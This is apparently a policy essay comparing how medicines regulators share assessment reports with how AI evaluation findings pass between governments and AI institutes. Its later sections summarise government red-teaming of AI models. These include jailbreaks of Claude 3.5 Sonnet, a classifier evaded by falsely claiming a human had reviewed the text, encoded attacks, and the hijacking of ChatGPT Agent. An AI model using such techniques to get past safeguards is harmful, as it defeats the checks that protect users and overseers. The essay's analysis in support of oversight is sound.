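Suppose the maker of the blood-pressure tablet applies through its South African subsidiary. The subsidiary gets the European reports from head office, including the questions and answers about the liver cases and the impurity, and files them with the application. SAHPRA's assessors check that the tablet is the same as the European one, read how the EMA's reviewers settled their doubts, and can then concentrate on local matters such as heat and humidity.

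At the same time, a small South African firm applies to sell a rival tablet, also new and approved in Europe. The firm holds only the local sales rights, and the foreign owner refuses to release the EMA's reports. SAHPRA asks for them, waits three months, and moves the application to full review. The firm doesn't have to start again, because both guidelines require the complete dossier even from applicants who hope for a shorter route.

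In the backlog project, Danks and colleagues found that new medicines took a median of 446 days to approve when both parts had an abridged review, and 619 days when both had a full review. At those medians, adding the three-month wait to a full review would mean the small firm got its approval after about 710 days, almost nine months later than its rival. Even 446 days is far longer than the 90-day maximum that IFPMA recommends for reviews of this kind.

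The true delay from lacking the reports may be smaller, since SAHPRA did not assign applications to the two routes at random. Large, well-organised companies were more likely to have the reports, and they might have answered questions faster on any route. But the review itself probably causes part of the gap. Companies took a median of 34 days to answer questions after an abridged quality review and 105 days after a full one. Danks and colleagues suspect that full reviews produce more demanding questions, some of which only the supplier of the active ingredient can answer.

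Nearly all of the incentive is a faster review. *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2025) compared fees at ten African regulators and found that only Zambia's charged less for an abridged review. SAHPRA charged the same for abridged and full reviews. Companies seem to value the time saved, as 25 of the 33 industry respondents to the study's survey would consider paying higher fees for faster access through reliance. The survey was small and asked about willingness to pay, so it shows that speed matters to these companies but not what they would disclose to get it.

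The default works because a company cannot sell a medicine until SAHPRA approves it, whereas an AI developer generally does not need such approval from a government that wants to read its evaluation findings.

Carrying out the threat of a full review is expensive for SAHPRA too. Assessors spent a median of 60.5 hours on a full quality review of a new medicine, compared with 19.4 hours on an abridged one. Their pay came to $2,773 for the full review and $636 for the abridged one. For generics, it came to $4,602 and $855. The 2025 study also reports an overall saving of $277,413, but this is less informative because it is the difference between the total cost of 85 full reviews and that of 103 abridged reviews of different applications.

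Companies still have an incentive to supply the report after a product is approved. If a company registered a product through reliance and later makes a major change that the reference agency has approved, it can send SAHPRA the approval and the full assessment report to have the change treated as more minor. Without the full report, the change stays major, and the company cannot make it in South Africa until SAHPRA issues an approval letter.

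### Support for demanding the full report

Other authorities have made the same demand as SAHPRA. For *Implementation of a Framework for an Abridged Review Using Good Reliance Practices*, Keyter and colleagues sent a questionnaire to nine authorities in 2019 or earlier. Six replied: those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel and Thailand, and the Gulf Health Council. Five of the six required unredacted reports for an abridged review.

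The regulators also described barriers to using the abridged route. Applicants did not send the unredacted reports, and some resisted using the route at all because they could not meet the requirements for supporting documents. A regulator that receives few abridged applications may therefore have a problem with missing reports without its records showing it.

Keyter and colleagues also drew on two focus groups of regulators, companies, academics and patient groups. The 16 participants in South Africa, who met in March 2018, agreed that agencies often redacted public reports so heavily that the reports could not support a decision. The 13 participants in Singapore, who met a year later, discussed WHO's draft guidance on reliance and noted that regulators could use shared inspection and manufacturing reports to confirm a drug's quality without repeating the work.

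This is useful evidence of what regulators ask for, but weaker evidence of what an African regulator needs, because none of the six was African and two of them, Australia's and Canada's, are agencies that SAHPRA itself relies on. At least one author was also affiliated with SAHPRA.

### Missing, late and redacted reports

Danks and colleagues report that only 20–30% of the medicine registration applications in South Africa's backlog qualified for an abridged review, which required the applicant to obtain and submit an unredacted report.

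Unredacted reports were easier to get for new medicines than for generics. Among the new medicines in the study, 43 of 72 had an unredacted quality report and 50 of 77 had a clinical one. Most of these reports came from the EMA, followed by the Australian agency. Only one clinical report and no quality reports came from the FDA, which may partly explain why SAHPRA later made an exception for American approvals.

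The letter of access rarely worked. SAHPRA received more than 130 letters but obtained fewer than five unredacted reports by contacting reference agencies directly, about 3% at best. The companies had already signed the letters, so refusal to consent cannot explain this. The study does not break down why the agencies sent so few reports, but it shows that a company's permission can achieve little if the agency holding the report has no duty to send it and no routine for doing so. SAHPRA later insisted on getting reports from applicants, which seems a reasonable response.

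When reports did arrive, assessors generally found enough in them to confirm that the South African product was the same as the one approved abroad. Some were more useful than others because agencies redacted them to different degrees. One clinical assessor said that the quality of the documents depended on whether the applicant was "well known, well established, and well capitalized". Multinational companies more often sent complete sets, including the questions and their answers.

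There is less evidence about delays. Assessors complained that some companies included later changes to a product without proof that the reference agency had approved them, and that getting this proof took a long time. Danks and colleagues do not give a typical waiting time for the reports themselves. All their data come from 2019 to 2022, before the stricter three-month limit, so they cannot show whether it has brought in more reports.

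### Who supplies the report on other African routes

Botswana's regulator seems to take a similar approach to South Africa's. In a 2025 assessment template from the Botswana Medicines Regulatory Authority (BoMRA), assessors record how the applicant provided its information on the active ingredient. One option is reliance "with unredacted RRA reports" (RRA stands for recognised regulatory authority). This implies that the reports come with the application, though it leaves open whether the foreign owner or the agency could send them separately.

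ZAZIBONA is a joint programme of regulators in southern Africa. Gray counts nine active members, including South Africa, Botswana, Zambia and Zimbabwe. One or more of them assess parts of a company's dossier, and the others use that work to reach their own decisions. The company still has to submit its data, but it does not need to obtain a report from a European or American agency, because the regulators write the assessment themselves.

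SAHPRA now has a route based on these assessments, which it announced in a notice to industry (SAHPRA, 2026). The same month, SAHPRA's *African Medicines Agency (AMA) Continental Listing Procedure* (2026) introduced a similar route for assessments under the framework of the African Medicines Agency, a new African Union body. This route also uses an assessment from a shared African process, so the applicant should not have to obtain a foreign report.

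### Dependence on the company

SAHPRA's approach may leave poorer regulators dependent on the companies they regulate. A company can choose which countries get the report, and so which regulators can work quickly. It can also choose a reference agency that was relatively uncritical of its product. A small local firm with nothing to hide may lose the faster route because a foreign owner will not help it.

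SAHPRA has some protection against selective reporting. For the quality review, it asks for the outcome of the application in every country where the company submitted it. For the clinical review, it asks for a detailed explanation if any recognised authority refused approval. A company could still submit its most favourable report, but it would have to disclose the less favourable decisions.

A stronger reply is that a company can prevent an abridged review by withholding the report, but it cannot stop SAHPRA from deciding, because SAHPRA has the complete dossier and can review it in full. SAHPRA had cleared its inherited backlog by December 2022, even though most applications to register a medicine had come without the reports needed for an abridged review.

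This took money that many regulators do not have. Danks and colleagues put the cost of the project's external assessors at about $2.7 million, and outside funders supported most of them. Many of the assessors came from other African regulators, including those of Zimbabwe, Zambia, Tanzania and Ghana. A regulator without this help might threaten a full review but be unable to do one, leaving the application in a queue. A company that expected good sales would still have a reason to send the report, but one with little interest in a small market might not bother, and patients there would wait longer or go without the drug.

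The objection is right about the weakest regulators, but taking companies out of the process would not be enough to solve the problem. The failed letters of access suggest that these regulators would then depend on foreign agencies instead. SAHPRA has since signed memoranda of understanding with the FDA, the EMA and several others, hoping to get more reports. Joint assessment through ZAZIBONA is a more direct way to reduce the dependence, but it needs strong reviewers within the group. In August 2025, only two of its nine active members, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, had reached WHO's maturity level 3 for medicines.

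## Laws that let agencies share without company consent

When a South African application relies on an FDA approval, the company that holds the approval must confirm in a letter that it wishes to share its confidential information. This special rule probably exists because of American law. The FDA may send a foreign regulator much of its information about a medicine without asking the company, but it usually needs the company's written permission to send manufacturing secrets. The EU's AI Act of 2024 looks more permissive because it allows officials to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU and does not mention the company's consent.

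### What the FDA can send abroad

The FDA's rule is *Communications with foreign government officials* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015), usually cited as 21 CFR 20.89. By default, a foreign official can receive only what any member of the public could. The rest of the rule lists exceptions.

The main exception is for confidential commercial information, such as unpublished trial results. It covers information in both the company's own submission and documents written by FDA staff, including assessment reports. The foreign agency must do similar work to the FDA's and show in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information from the public. It must also promise in writing not to disclose the information unless the sponsor (the company behind the application) gives written permission or the FDA confirms in writing that the information is no longer confidential.

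The FDA must then find that the sponsor has authorised the disclosure in writing, that public health would benefit if the foreign government had the information, or that the disclosure is to a foreign scientist visiting the FDA for a joint review or long-term training. Any one of these findings is enough, so the FDA can rely on public health even if the sponsor objects.

Trade secrets about manufacturing get stronger protection. Under 20.89, the FDA may not send them abroad without express written authorisation from whoever submitted them. For the earlier blood-pressure tablet, these secrets would include the reaction temperature and the synthesis steps. If the supplier of the active ingredient sent its part of the file directly to the FDA, the supplier would have to give permission. A visiting scientist may see trade secrets when the joint work requires it, but the FDA keeps physical control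 of the information.

In 2012 Congress gave the FDA a narrow way to share trade secrets with foreign governments without company consent, under section 708 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 379). The FDA's Commissioner or a more senior official must first certify that the foreign government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. That government must also sign an agreement to protect the information until the sponsor permits disclosure or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

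Even then, the FDA may share trade secrets in only two situations. It may share them in connection with a factory inspection if the foreign government could lawfully obtain the information another way and will use it only for civil regulation. It may also share them as part of an investigation, or to warn that one may be needed, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

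| Information | Company's consent | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential commercial information | Not required | Recipient's written assurances and a public-health finding |
| Manufacturing secrets in a routine assessment report | Required | Written authorisation from whoever submitted them |
| Trade secrets in an inspection report | Not required | Certified government, civil regulatory use only |
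| Trade secrets about a drug likely to cause serious harm | Not required | Certified government, investigation or warning |
| Trade secrets shown to a visiting scientist | Not required | Necessary for joint review or training, FDA keeps control |

Most requests under the reliance schemes fall in the second row. A regulator that wants to approve an ordinary medicine quickly needs the company's consent to get the manufacturing secrets in the FDA's report, because it is not inspecting a factory or investigating a dangerous drug.

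The FDA can also share confidential commercial information with international organisations such as WHO, under its rule *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (2000). But this requires the submitter's consent, according to an archived FDA page about the rule. A WHO procedure that used FDA reports would therefore need consent even for material that the FDA could send directly to a national regulator without it.

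### The 2017 arrangement with the EU

According to NovaMedica (2016), Dara Corrigan, then a senior FDA official, said that the FDA had long received unredacted inspection reports from the EMA but that FDA policy prevented it from sharing the trade secrets in its own reports. Congress had changed the law in 2012 to allow this sharing, so the legal power alone was not enough to start the exchange.

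The FDA could send full inspection reports, including trade secrets, only after it signed a confidentiality commitment with the European Commission and the EMA in August 2017, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017). The two sides were preparing to recognise each other's factory inspections, and a regulator that accepts another's inspection instead of doing its own needs to know what the inspectors found.

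The 2017 change covered reports on factories. It did not give the EMA access to every trade secret in the FDA's assessment reports, which are still subject to the limits in section 708.

In commitments that the FDA has published, the EMA and the European Commission's health department promise to use trade secrets from inspections only for civil and administrative regulation. If someone requests the documents under EU transparency law, both bodies promise to rely in good faith on that law's exceptions to refuse, although the EU's courts decide how far those exceptions go. They also promise to tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament tries to obtain the information, unless doing so would harm the inquiry.

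The EMA may pass on trade secrets it receives from the FDA to an EU country's regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information. *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reported that the FDA planned to negotiate with each EU country, using the new text as a template. In the meantime, the EMA could continue to pass on other non-public information from the FDA.

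The signatories did not intend the commitment to create legal rights or obligations. If the EMA broke a promise, the FDA's practical response would be to stop sharing, and according to the commitment, public disclosure could seriously jeopardise future cooperation. The commitment also leaves the sharing of trade secrets to the FDA's discretion, so the FDA decides on each request itself.

American law also protects certain drug information that comes from foreign agencies. Under section 708, the US government need not release this information in response to a freedom of information request if the foreign agency supplied it voluntarily, in confidence and under a written agreement. If the agreement sets no end date, this protection lasts at most 36 months, after which the ordinary exemptions still apply.

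### A company objects in the United States

Suppose a foreign regulator asks the FDA for its full report on the blood-pressure tablet. The regulator has signed a confidentiality commitment but is not certified to receive trade secrets. The manufacturer objects because a firm in the regulator's country makes a competing drug and has close ties to the government.

The FDA decides what to share, and it would probably send only part of the report. It could send the trial results, including the six liver cases, after finding that this would serve public health. The company might persuade the FDA's officials not to send them, but it could not stop them. The officials would have to remove the reaction temperature and other process secrets, because the company has not authorised their disclosure. The foreign regulator would receive most of what it needs to judge the drug's risks, but perhaps not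 enough to confirm that a local factory makes the drug in the same way.

If new reports linked the tablet to fatal liver failure and the foreign government had a certification, the FDA could send it even the process secrets as part of an investigation, for example into whether an impurity had caused the deaths. The company could not prevent this by withholding consent.

Rule 20.89 does not require the FDA to notify a company before sharing its information, or to give the company a formal chance to object. A company that heard of the request in time could argue that a passage was a trade secret and not merely commercial information. It would have to rely on another law to block the disclosure of anything else.

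The FDA expects foreign agencies to report a suspected leak within one day of discovering it, according to its staff procedure *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023). The FDA can stop sharing while it investigates and may propose ending the commitment. If commercial information or a trade secret has leaked, the FDA asks the foreign agency to tell the owner, but without naming the employee responsible or the people who received the information, so a manufacturer might learn that its process had leaked but not which rival had it.

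If confidential information is improperly disclosed, its owner may sue the FDA and its staff for damages, and FDA employees can face criminal penalties. Under WHO's model consent letter, the company promises to hold the reference agency harmless, so FDA officials have good reason to ask for consent even when the law does not require it. They once did so routinely, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA May Seek Industry's Blanket Consent For Trade Secret Info Release*, which reported that the agency was looking for an alternative to asking companies case by case.

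### What the EU's AI Office can obtain

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, including the results of their own evaluations, and the office can request it. If this information is not enough to tell whether a developer is complying with the law, the office can test the model itself.

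The office can run such tests under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, a power that took effect on 2 August 2026. It can also use this power to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office demand access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the computers that run it, along with every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests, which helps keep the test questions secret from the developer.

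The AI Office could thus produce all four layers of the evaluation described earlier, from the headline finding to the transcripts and working attacks. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes unreleased models still in research or development, so the office cannot count on this power for the pre-release tests that developers voluntarily let some AI institutes run.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. They must protect the information, declare their interests and maintain security procedures. The Commission must assess those procedures before it appoints the experts. A developer may object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but it cannot veto the appointment.

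If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, including secrets that other companies supplied. They must agree not to show the documents to anyone who has not signed the same terms, including the developer. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the document's owner more than it would help the developer's defence.

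### Exchange with regulators outside the EU

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the law to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Officials may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A foreign regulator that asks for an evaluation's transcripts a year later might therefore find that they have been deleted.

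The fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU, where necessary and in line with relevant international and trade agreements. They must have a confidentiality arrangement with those authorities "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". Unlike the FDA's rule, the paragraph does not treat trade secrets separately or require the developer's consent to share any of them.

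The phrase "regulatory authorities" may exclude some of the bodies that most want the findings. Many AI institutes have no power to approve, ban or fine anyone, so the Commission might decide that they do not qualify. It could perhaps deal instead with a regulator in the same country, but that regulator might have no one who can interpret the transcripts.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 78 unchanged. It amends Articles 77 and 95 but none of the confidentiality and evaluation provisions between them. It also adds powers over AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. For instance, the AI Office now supervises most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model, and can inspect that developer's premises in the EU.

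Information that the office collects under these new powers may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". A developer could argue that this rules out sharing the information with a foreign authority that wants to enforce its own law. The Commission could answer that Article 78 is part of the same regulation and expressly allows such exchanges. The restriction does not apply to evaluations of models, so the office's ability to share might depend on whether it tested a model or the chatbot built on it.

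The amending law is stricter about one exchange within the EU. According to its preamble, officials need the company's consent to use information from an AI Act case to enforce the EU's law on online platforms, or to use information from a platform case to enforce the AI Act. It is odd that a company can refuse this use inside the EU but has no express right to refuse a transfer abroad.

It is unclear whether any confidentiality arrangement under Article 78 exists yet. The closest known candidate is an agreement between the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which the European Commission announced in *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). It covers information exchange and joint testing, according to a summary with the same title by Connected Automated Driving (2024). But an agreement to exchange information may not guarantee adequate confidentiality, and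 the Singaporean institute would also have to count as a regulatory authority.

### A developer objects in the EU

Suppose the AI Office has tested how well a released model can carry out cyberattacks, and a regulator outside the EU asks for the full findings. The developer objects that the test transcripts would show competitors how its safeguards work.

The Commission decides whether to share them, and would first have to establish that the requesting body is a regulatory authority, that a suitable confidentiality arrangement is in place, and that the exchange is necessary. If the regulator only wants to know whether the model is dangerous, the scores and a description of the method may be enough. The Commission could also withhold the exact wording that defeats the safeguards, because Article 78 protects public security as well as the developer's business.

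The developer's right to object is uncertain. Under the July 2026 implementing regulation, when the Commission intends to disclose information that a company has called confidential, it tells the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision, and must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. So if the developer objected on 8 March and received the decision on 10 March, the Commission could not disclose the findings before 17 March.

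However, that procedure is for documents from proceedings that could lead to a fine, and the regulation does not mention transfers to foreign authorities. If the procedure did apply, the developer would at least get notice and written reasons, and could use them to ask the EU's courts to stop the disclosure. Otherwise, the developer might not learn of the transfer until afterwards.

A developer might also try to label nearly everything a trade secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade-secret claims as a difficulty in enforcing the Act. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require the company to justify its claim for each document and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

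### Memoranda between AI institutes

Several governments have signed cooperation agreements for their AI institutes. Britain and the United States did so in April 2024 (UK government, *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, 2024), and Australia later signed separate memoranda with Canada and Britain. At least one of these agreements is much weaker than the confidentiality arrangements that medicines regulators use, although the two kinds look similar.

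The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) lets the two countries exchange information about AI risks and evaluations. Each country is expected to keep the other's material confidential, subject to its own laws and policies. If Australia wanted to pass Canadian findings to another government, it would "seek to provide reasonable notice" to Canada and tell the recipient that the findings were confidential. The memorandum does not clearly require Canada's permission, and it gives the developer no role.

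The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and every exchange under it must comply with domestic law. It therefore gives neither institute a new power to release information a developer has supplied in confidence. It also does not authorise the exchange of classified information. If Canada classified the transcripts of a test on biological weapons, it would need another way to share them with Australia.

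### Whether a legal power works better than consent

The main argument for legal powers to share without consent is that a company is most likely to withhold consent when its product has done badly. A manufacturer may hesitate to share a report that links its tablet to liver failure, for example. Section 708 removes the company's veto in cases of serious harm, but only for sharing with certified governments. An AI developer would have a similar reason to hide a finding that its safeguards fail, but under Article 78 its refusal would not by itself prevent agencies from sharing the finding.

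Legal powers would also prevent some of the selective sharing that consent allows. A company could not choose which countries learn of a problem if the agency that holds the report can contact them directly. It also could not make a regulator stop using a report by leaving the procedure, as it can under the WHO undertakings.

One objection is that companies will be less candid if they cannot control where their information goes. This seems less of a concern for information required in a medicines application or an AI Act investigation, because the company has to supply it anyway, than for information companies volunteer. A developer's engineers might explain an unexpected test result in an informal call if they trust the testers to keep it private, but send a short answer through their lawyers if it might reach a foreign government. The risk is greatest for AI institutes that test models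 by agreement, since a developer can stop cooperating.

Companies have kept selling medicines in the United States since the FDA began sharing full inspection reports with the EU, but this is weak evidence that they are still as open with inspectors as before. They could hardly leave the American market in protest, and a company that had become less open would not announce it.

The risk of leaks grows with each recipient, whether or not the company consented. But when the law lets an agency share without consent, the company must trust the agency's judgement about which countries can keep the report confidential. A court could at least award damages if a tablet's manufacturing process leaked, but if the leak revealed how to defeat an AI model's safeguards, even an order to destroy the copies might come too late to prevent misuse.

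Unequal access is probably the most serious weakness of these laws. The FDA has certified the Swiss medicines agency, as well as the EU bodies, to receive trade secrets, and has made a similar commitment covering the British agency. These agencies have large staffs. A small regulator that has never received trade secrets would find it hard to show that it can protect them. The WHO procedures, which accept a regulator's own assurance, reach far more of the countries that need help.

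Even a country with an agreement cannot insist on receiving a report. According to the FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments*, such a commitment must be in place before the agency can share non-public information, but it never obliges the agency to share. Similarly, under Article 78 the Commission "may" exchange information. The agency can refuse because it is short of staff, fears a lawsuit or does not trust the government asking, even when the company would have agreed.

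## What AI developers have allowed the British and American institutes to share

Britain's AISI has no regulatory power, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot order a developer to let it test a model. Like its American counterpart, it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. What either institute may tell another government therefore depends largely on the terms each developer has accepted, most of which are secret. Outsiders can still learn a fair amount from official announcements, company posts and published test results.

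### The transfer of June 2024

In June 2024 the American company Anthropic gave AISI access to its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it. AISI tested the model and passed its results to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. This is the clearest known case of an AI institute giving another government its findings on a named model that a developer had supplied before release.

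Anthropic itself announced the transfer. In the passage that MeriTalk quotes, it said AISI had shared the results under a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes, which Britain and the United States had signed that April. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries would share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models.

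Anthropic was not a party to that memorandum. It knew about the transfer and seems to have been content with it, but the quoted passage attributes the transfer to the governments' partnership and does not mention the company's permission. Perhaps Anthropic had already agreed to such sharing in its terms with AISI, or perhaps AISI did not think it had to ask. Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* that AISI would later publish part of its results, so the American institute probably saw more than the public did. It is not known whether the American institute received only scores or also transcripts and working attacks.

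This precedent was also an easy case for sharing, because the findings went to Anthropic's home government. The company had little reason to fear that American officials would pass its secrets to a foreign competitor, and it would soon give those officials access to its models anyway.

That August, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, says the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration with" its British partner. That would be hard to do without discussing test results, so both companies presumably expected the two institutes to share them.

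### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

Each institute ran its own tests, which for the Claude model covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the safeguards. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe working together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. They must therefore have shared at least some results, although they did not publish a list of what they exchanged.

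Anthropic saw the findings before it released the model, and the public saw them four weeks after the release, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the longer technical report. The model solved 32.5% of the 40 publicly available hacking challenges that the American institute set. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and reported that the model solved 36% of the challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level. Both institutes got past the safeguards without much difficulty. AISI used a mixture of public and private jailbreaks (inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse), and the published summary does not give the wording of the private ones.

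The technical report describes the testing method in some detail. A government that had no part in the tests could read which software tools the model had, how the testers counted repeated attempts, and how they calculated the margins of error. It could also read that the testers had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores might understate what a determined user could achieve. Such a government could therefore see most of the second layer of an evaluation finding, the method and scores, without needing a consent letter.

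AISI tested the model's biological abilities but stated that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and only the American results appeared. The same happened with o1. AISI gave no reason, but concern about biological weapons seems a more likely explanation than a company's commercial interest. Information that could help someone make such a weapon would be sensitive whoever owned it, and AISI did publish unflattering results about the safeguards. The findings may still have contained Anthropic's or OpenAI's secrets. It is unclear whether AISI showed the unpublished findings to the Americans.

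For the o1 test, the American institute had help from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency on cyberattacks, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology. OpenAI's consent to testing by one institute therefore also involved specialists from at least four other American bodies. NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* 13 days after the model's release, and OpenAI had again seen the findings first. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentioned the institutes' evaluations but did not include them.

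The o1 test also raised the problem that medicines regulators call sameness. The version OpenAI supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes adapted their set-up to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version more suited to tools might perform better, and made no claims about any other version. A third government reading the results would have needed to learn from OpenAI how the tested version differed from the one its citizens were using.

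### Safeguard details that developers gave in 2025

During 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI let the institutes much further into their systems. Both companies described the work in posts on 12 September.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the step-by-step reasoning of the models it uses to watch for dangerous requests, and switched off the system that would normally ban their accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product and others by retraining the classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content.

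CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. At first the flaws looked useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

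Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, details of its safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, and specific lists of prohibited requests. It also let testers see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether each change to an attack had helped. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could evade one classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so effectively that the company rebuilt its safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw.

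Two American companies gave this material, which belongs to the most sensitive part of a finding, to a British government body as well as to their own government. That is good evidence that developers will trust a foreign institute with dangerous details, but weaker evidence that they would let it pass those details on. Neither company's post says whether AISI or CAISI could share the material with anyone else. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had "non-public tooling and safeguard details" and praises its collaboration with CAISI, but doesn't give the sharing terms either.

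The companies also benefited, because expert attackers found weaknesses in their products and helped to fix them, apparently without charge. They consented because the tests were useful to them, whereas medicines companies consent to gain access to a market. A government that only wants to read the results cannot offer this help, which may be the largest obstacle to extending the British and American arrangements to other countries.

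A developer might more readily agree to share vulnerability reports with other governments once it had repaired the product. A developer can fix a flaw in a day and then describe it in public, as Anthropic did with the false note about human review. Sharing would still not always be safe, because an attack that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's.

### Published memoranda and undisclosed contracts

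Developers have signed several documents with governments, of which the public can read only some.

| Parties | Date | What is public | Confidentiality terms | Terms on sharing with other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024, since updated | Announcement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, though the 2024 announcement mentions work with AISI |
| UK government with Anthropic | February 2025 | Full text | None | None |
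| Japan's AI Safety Institute with Anthropic | October 2025 | Summary | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Australian government with Anthropic | April 2026 | Full text | None | None |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Announcement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| AISI with Microsoft | May 2026 | Announcement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The documents published in full are mostly about economic opportunity. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one paragraph on AISI, in which the two sides agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which leaves room for a separate contract on testing but does not confirm that one exists.

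The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* contains the same phrase. Under its section on technical information, the two sides may set up a new information-sharing programme with AISI and "deepen knowledge across government" about what models can do. This suggests OpenAI expects its information to reach British departments beyond AISI. Google DeepMind signed a wider memorandum with the government in December 2025, and *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a companion agreement with AISI on safety research.

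The contracts for the testing itself do not seem to have been released in either country. Readers therefore cannot check whether they define confidential information, how long any duty of secrecy lasts, or whether an institute must ask the developer before sharing a finding with another government. WHO publishes model letters and participation agreements that cover all of these points, even though the reports they protect are secret. Publishing the terms of an AI testing agreement would not reveal anything about a model, so there is no obvious reason why developers and governments could not do the same.

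A minister's answer in parliament hints at the undisclosed terms. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked which developers had given AISI early access to their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give a "running commentary" because of "commercial and security sensitivities", but said that AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If even the existence of a test can be confidential, a foreign government may not know there is a finding to request. Medicines regulators rarely face this difficulty, because an approval is public even when the full report is not.

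In May 2026 the American institute, CAISI, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes wide sharing within the American government. Evaluators from many agencies may take part, and a task force of national security experts gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. If officials classify a result, it can't be sent abroad with the developer's consent alone.

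The 2024 announcement named the British institute as a partner, but the May 2026 announcement mentions no foreign government, though it does mention understanding "the state of international AI competition". The change could reflect a turn away from sharing with allies, or the press release may have left out an arrangement that still exists. Microsoft signed with both AISI and CAISI that month, so at least one developer was still dealing with both governments.

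### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. Other foreign governments could not test the model, and those findings were their main independent evidence about it.

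UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results of two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

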